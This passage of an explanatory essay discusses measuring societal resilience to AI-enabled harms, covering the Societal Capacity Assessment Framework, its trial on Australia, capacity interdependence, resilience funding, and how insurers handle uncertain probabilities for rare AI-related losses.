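A catastrophe model for hurricanes includes the strength of the roofs as well as the wind. Tests of an AI model's dangerous abilities are closer to measuring only the wind. *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (Gandhi, Cihon and colleagues, 2025) proposes also measuring the condition of the affected society, usually a whole country, under three headings.

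Vulnerability here means background conditions that make a society easier to harm, such as heavy reliance on digital services or poor public health. Coping capacity covers whatever helps people respond to a shock and recover soon afterwards. For cyberattacks, it includes the supply of security specialists and how widely people install patches; for biological attacks, emergency services and stocks of medicine. Adaptive capacity covers slower measures that change the risk itself, such as training more specialists or screening orders for synthetic DNA.

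Two countries could face very different risks from the same model. If one installs patches promptly and the other doesn't, a model that exploits known software flaws will do more harm in the second country, even though its test score is the same.

Gandhi and colleagues applied the framework to Australia using public data. They found possible improvements, including larger medical stockpiles and better security practices in government, but gave no overall score. Much of the data came from international rankings, which compare Australia with other countries but don't show whether it does well enough. Up-to-date figures were hard to get, and nobody knows how much weight each indicator should have.

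The framework also measures capacity more directly than load. Gandhi and colleagues suggest counting GitHub users as a rough guide to the number of security professionals, but a country can have many programmers and still have nobody free to fix an urgent flaw. The indicators for cyberattacks and biological attacks are separate, so they don't show whether a country could cope with both in the same month.

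The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) uses Hurricane Sandy to show how one kind of capacity depends on another. After the storm hit New York in 2012, the airports reopened fairly quickly, but flights were still late because road and rail delays kept airline staff from getting to work. A score for airports alone would not have included this dependence on roads and rail.

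AI itself can also help build resilience by detecting unusual activity on networks, finding software flaws before attackers do, converting old code into safer forms and speeding up the development of medicines. Google's Big Sleep agent reportedly foiled an attempt to exploit a software flaw in 2025. But there is little evidence about how well most resilience measures work, since many are new and haven't been systematically evaluated.

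Funding for resilience is uneven and hard to add up. The UK's AI Security Institute has offered up to £4 million in grants for protecting social systems, while private investment in generative AI was $33.9 billion in 2024. The OpenAI Foundation has pledged $25 billion to resilience and other causes combined. Bengio and colleagues explain that everyone shares the benefits of resilience, so each company has a reason to spend too little on it.

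### Guesses with decimal places

A model built from scenarios and expert opinion can make guesses look like measurements. In the invented insurance example, the spreading attack had a 0.5% chance of happening each year, and the 1-in-250-year loss was $400 million. If the chance were 0.3%, the 1-in-250-year loss would fall to $105 million, the combined cost of an outage and a faulty update. No expert can tell 0.5% from 0.3% for something that has never happened, but the amount of capital the insurer holds might depend on that difference.

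One reply is that people who refuse to estimate are still guessing. An insurer with silent coverage already prices AI risk at roughly zero. Governments have the same problem, which Bengio and colleagues call the "evidence dilemma". They may adopt useless measures if they act too early, or leave people unprotected if they wait for proof.

Trout and colleagues also point to nuclear power. Insurers in the 1970s had very little data, but they estimated about one serious incident per 400 reactor-years, and a later study found that this was the right order of magnitude. It probably helped that they employed engineers and inspected the plants. A government report of the time put the figure at one in 20,000, about 50 times lower. So experts can estimate rare events well, but a precise official figure can be badly wrong, and in the 1970s it would have been hard to know which estimate to believe.

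Some decisions don't need a precise probability. In a RAND paper, *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, Jackson (2026) compares four possible futures in which AI brings large benefits but accidents and disruption do different amounts of damage. Without knowing which future is most likely, he can argue that resilience would help a country in all of them, and would help more as the accidents got worse. The argument doesn't show how much a country should spend on resilience, because that depends on the probabilities.

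Insurers can limit how much they could lose through any one model provider. With a limit of $100 million, a fault at that provider can't cost an insurer more than that, whether the chance of a fault is 0.3% or 3%. To set the limit, the insurer has to know which provider each customer uses, which it can ask on the application form.
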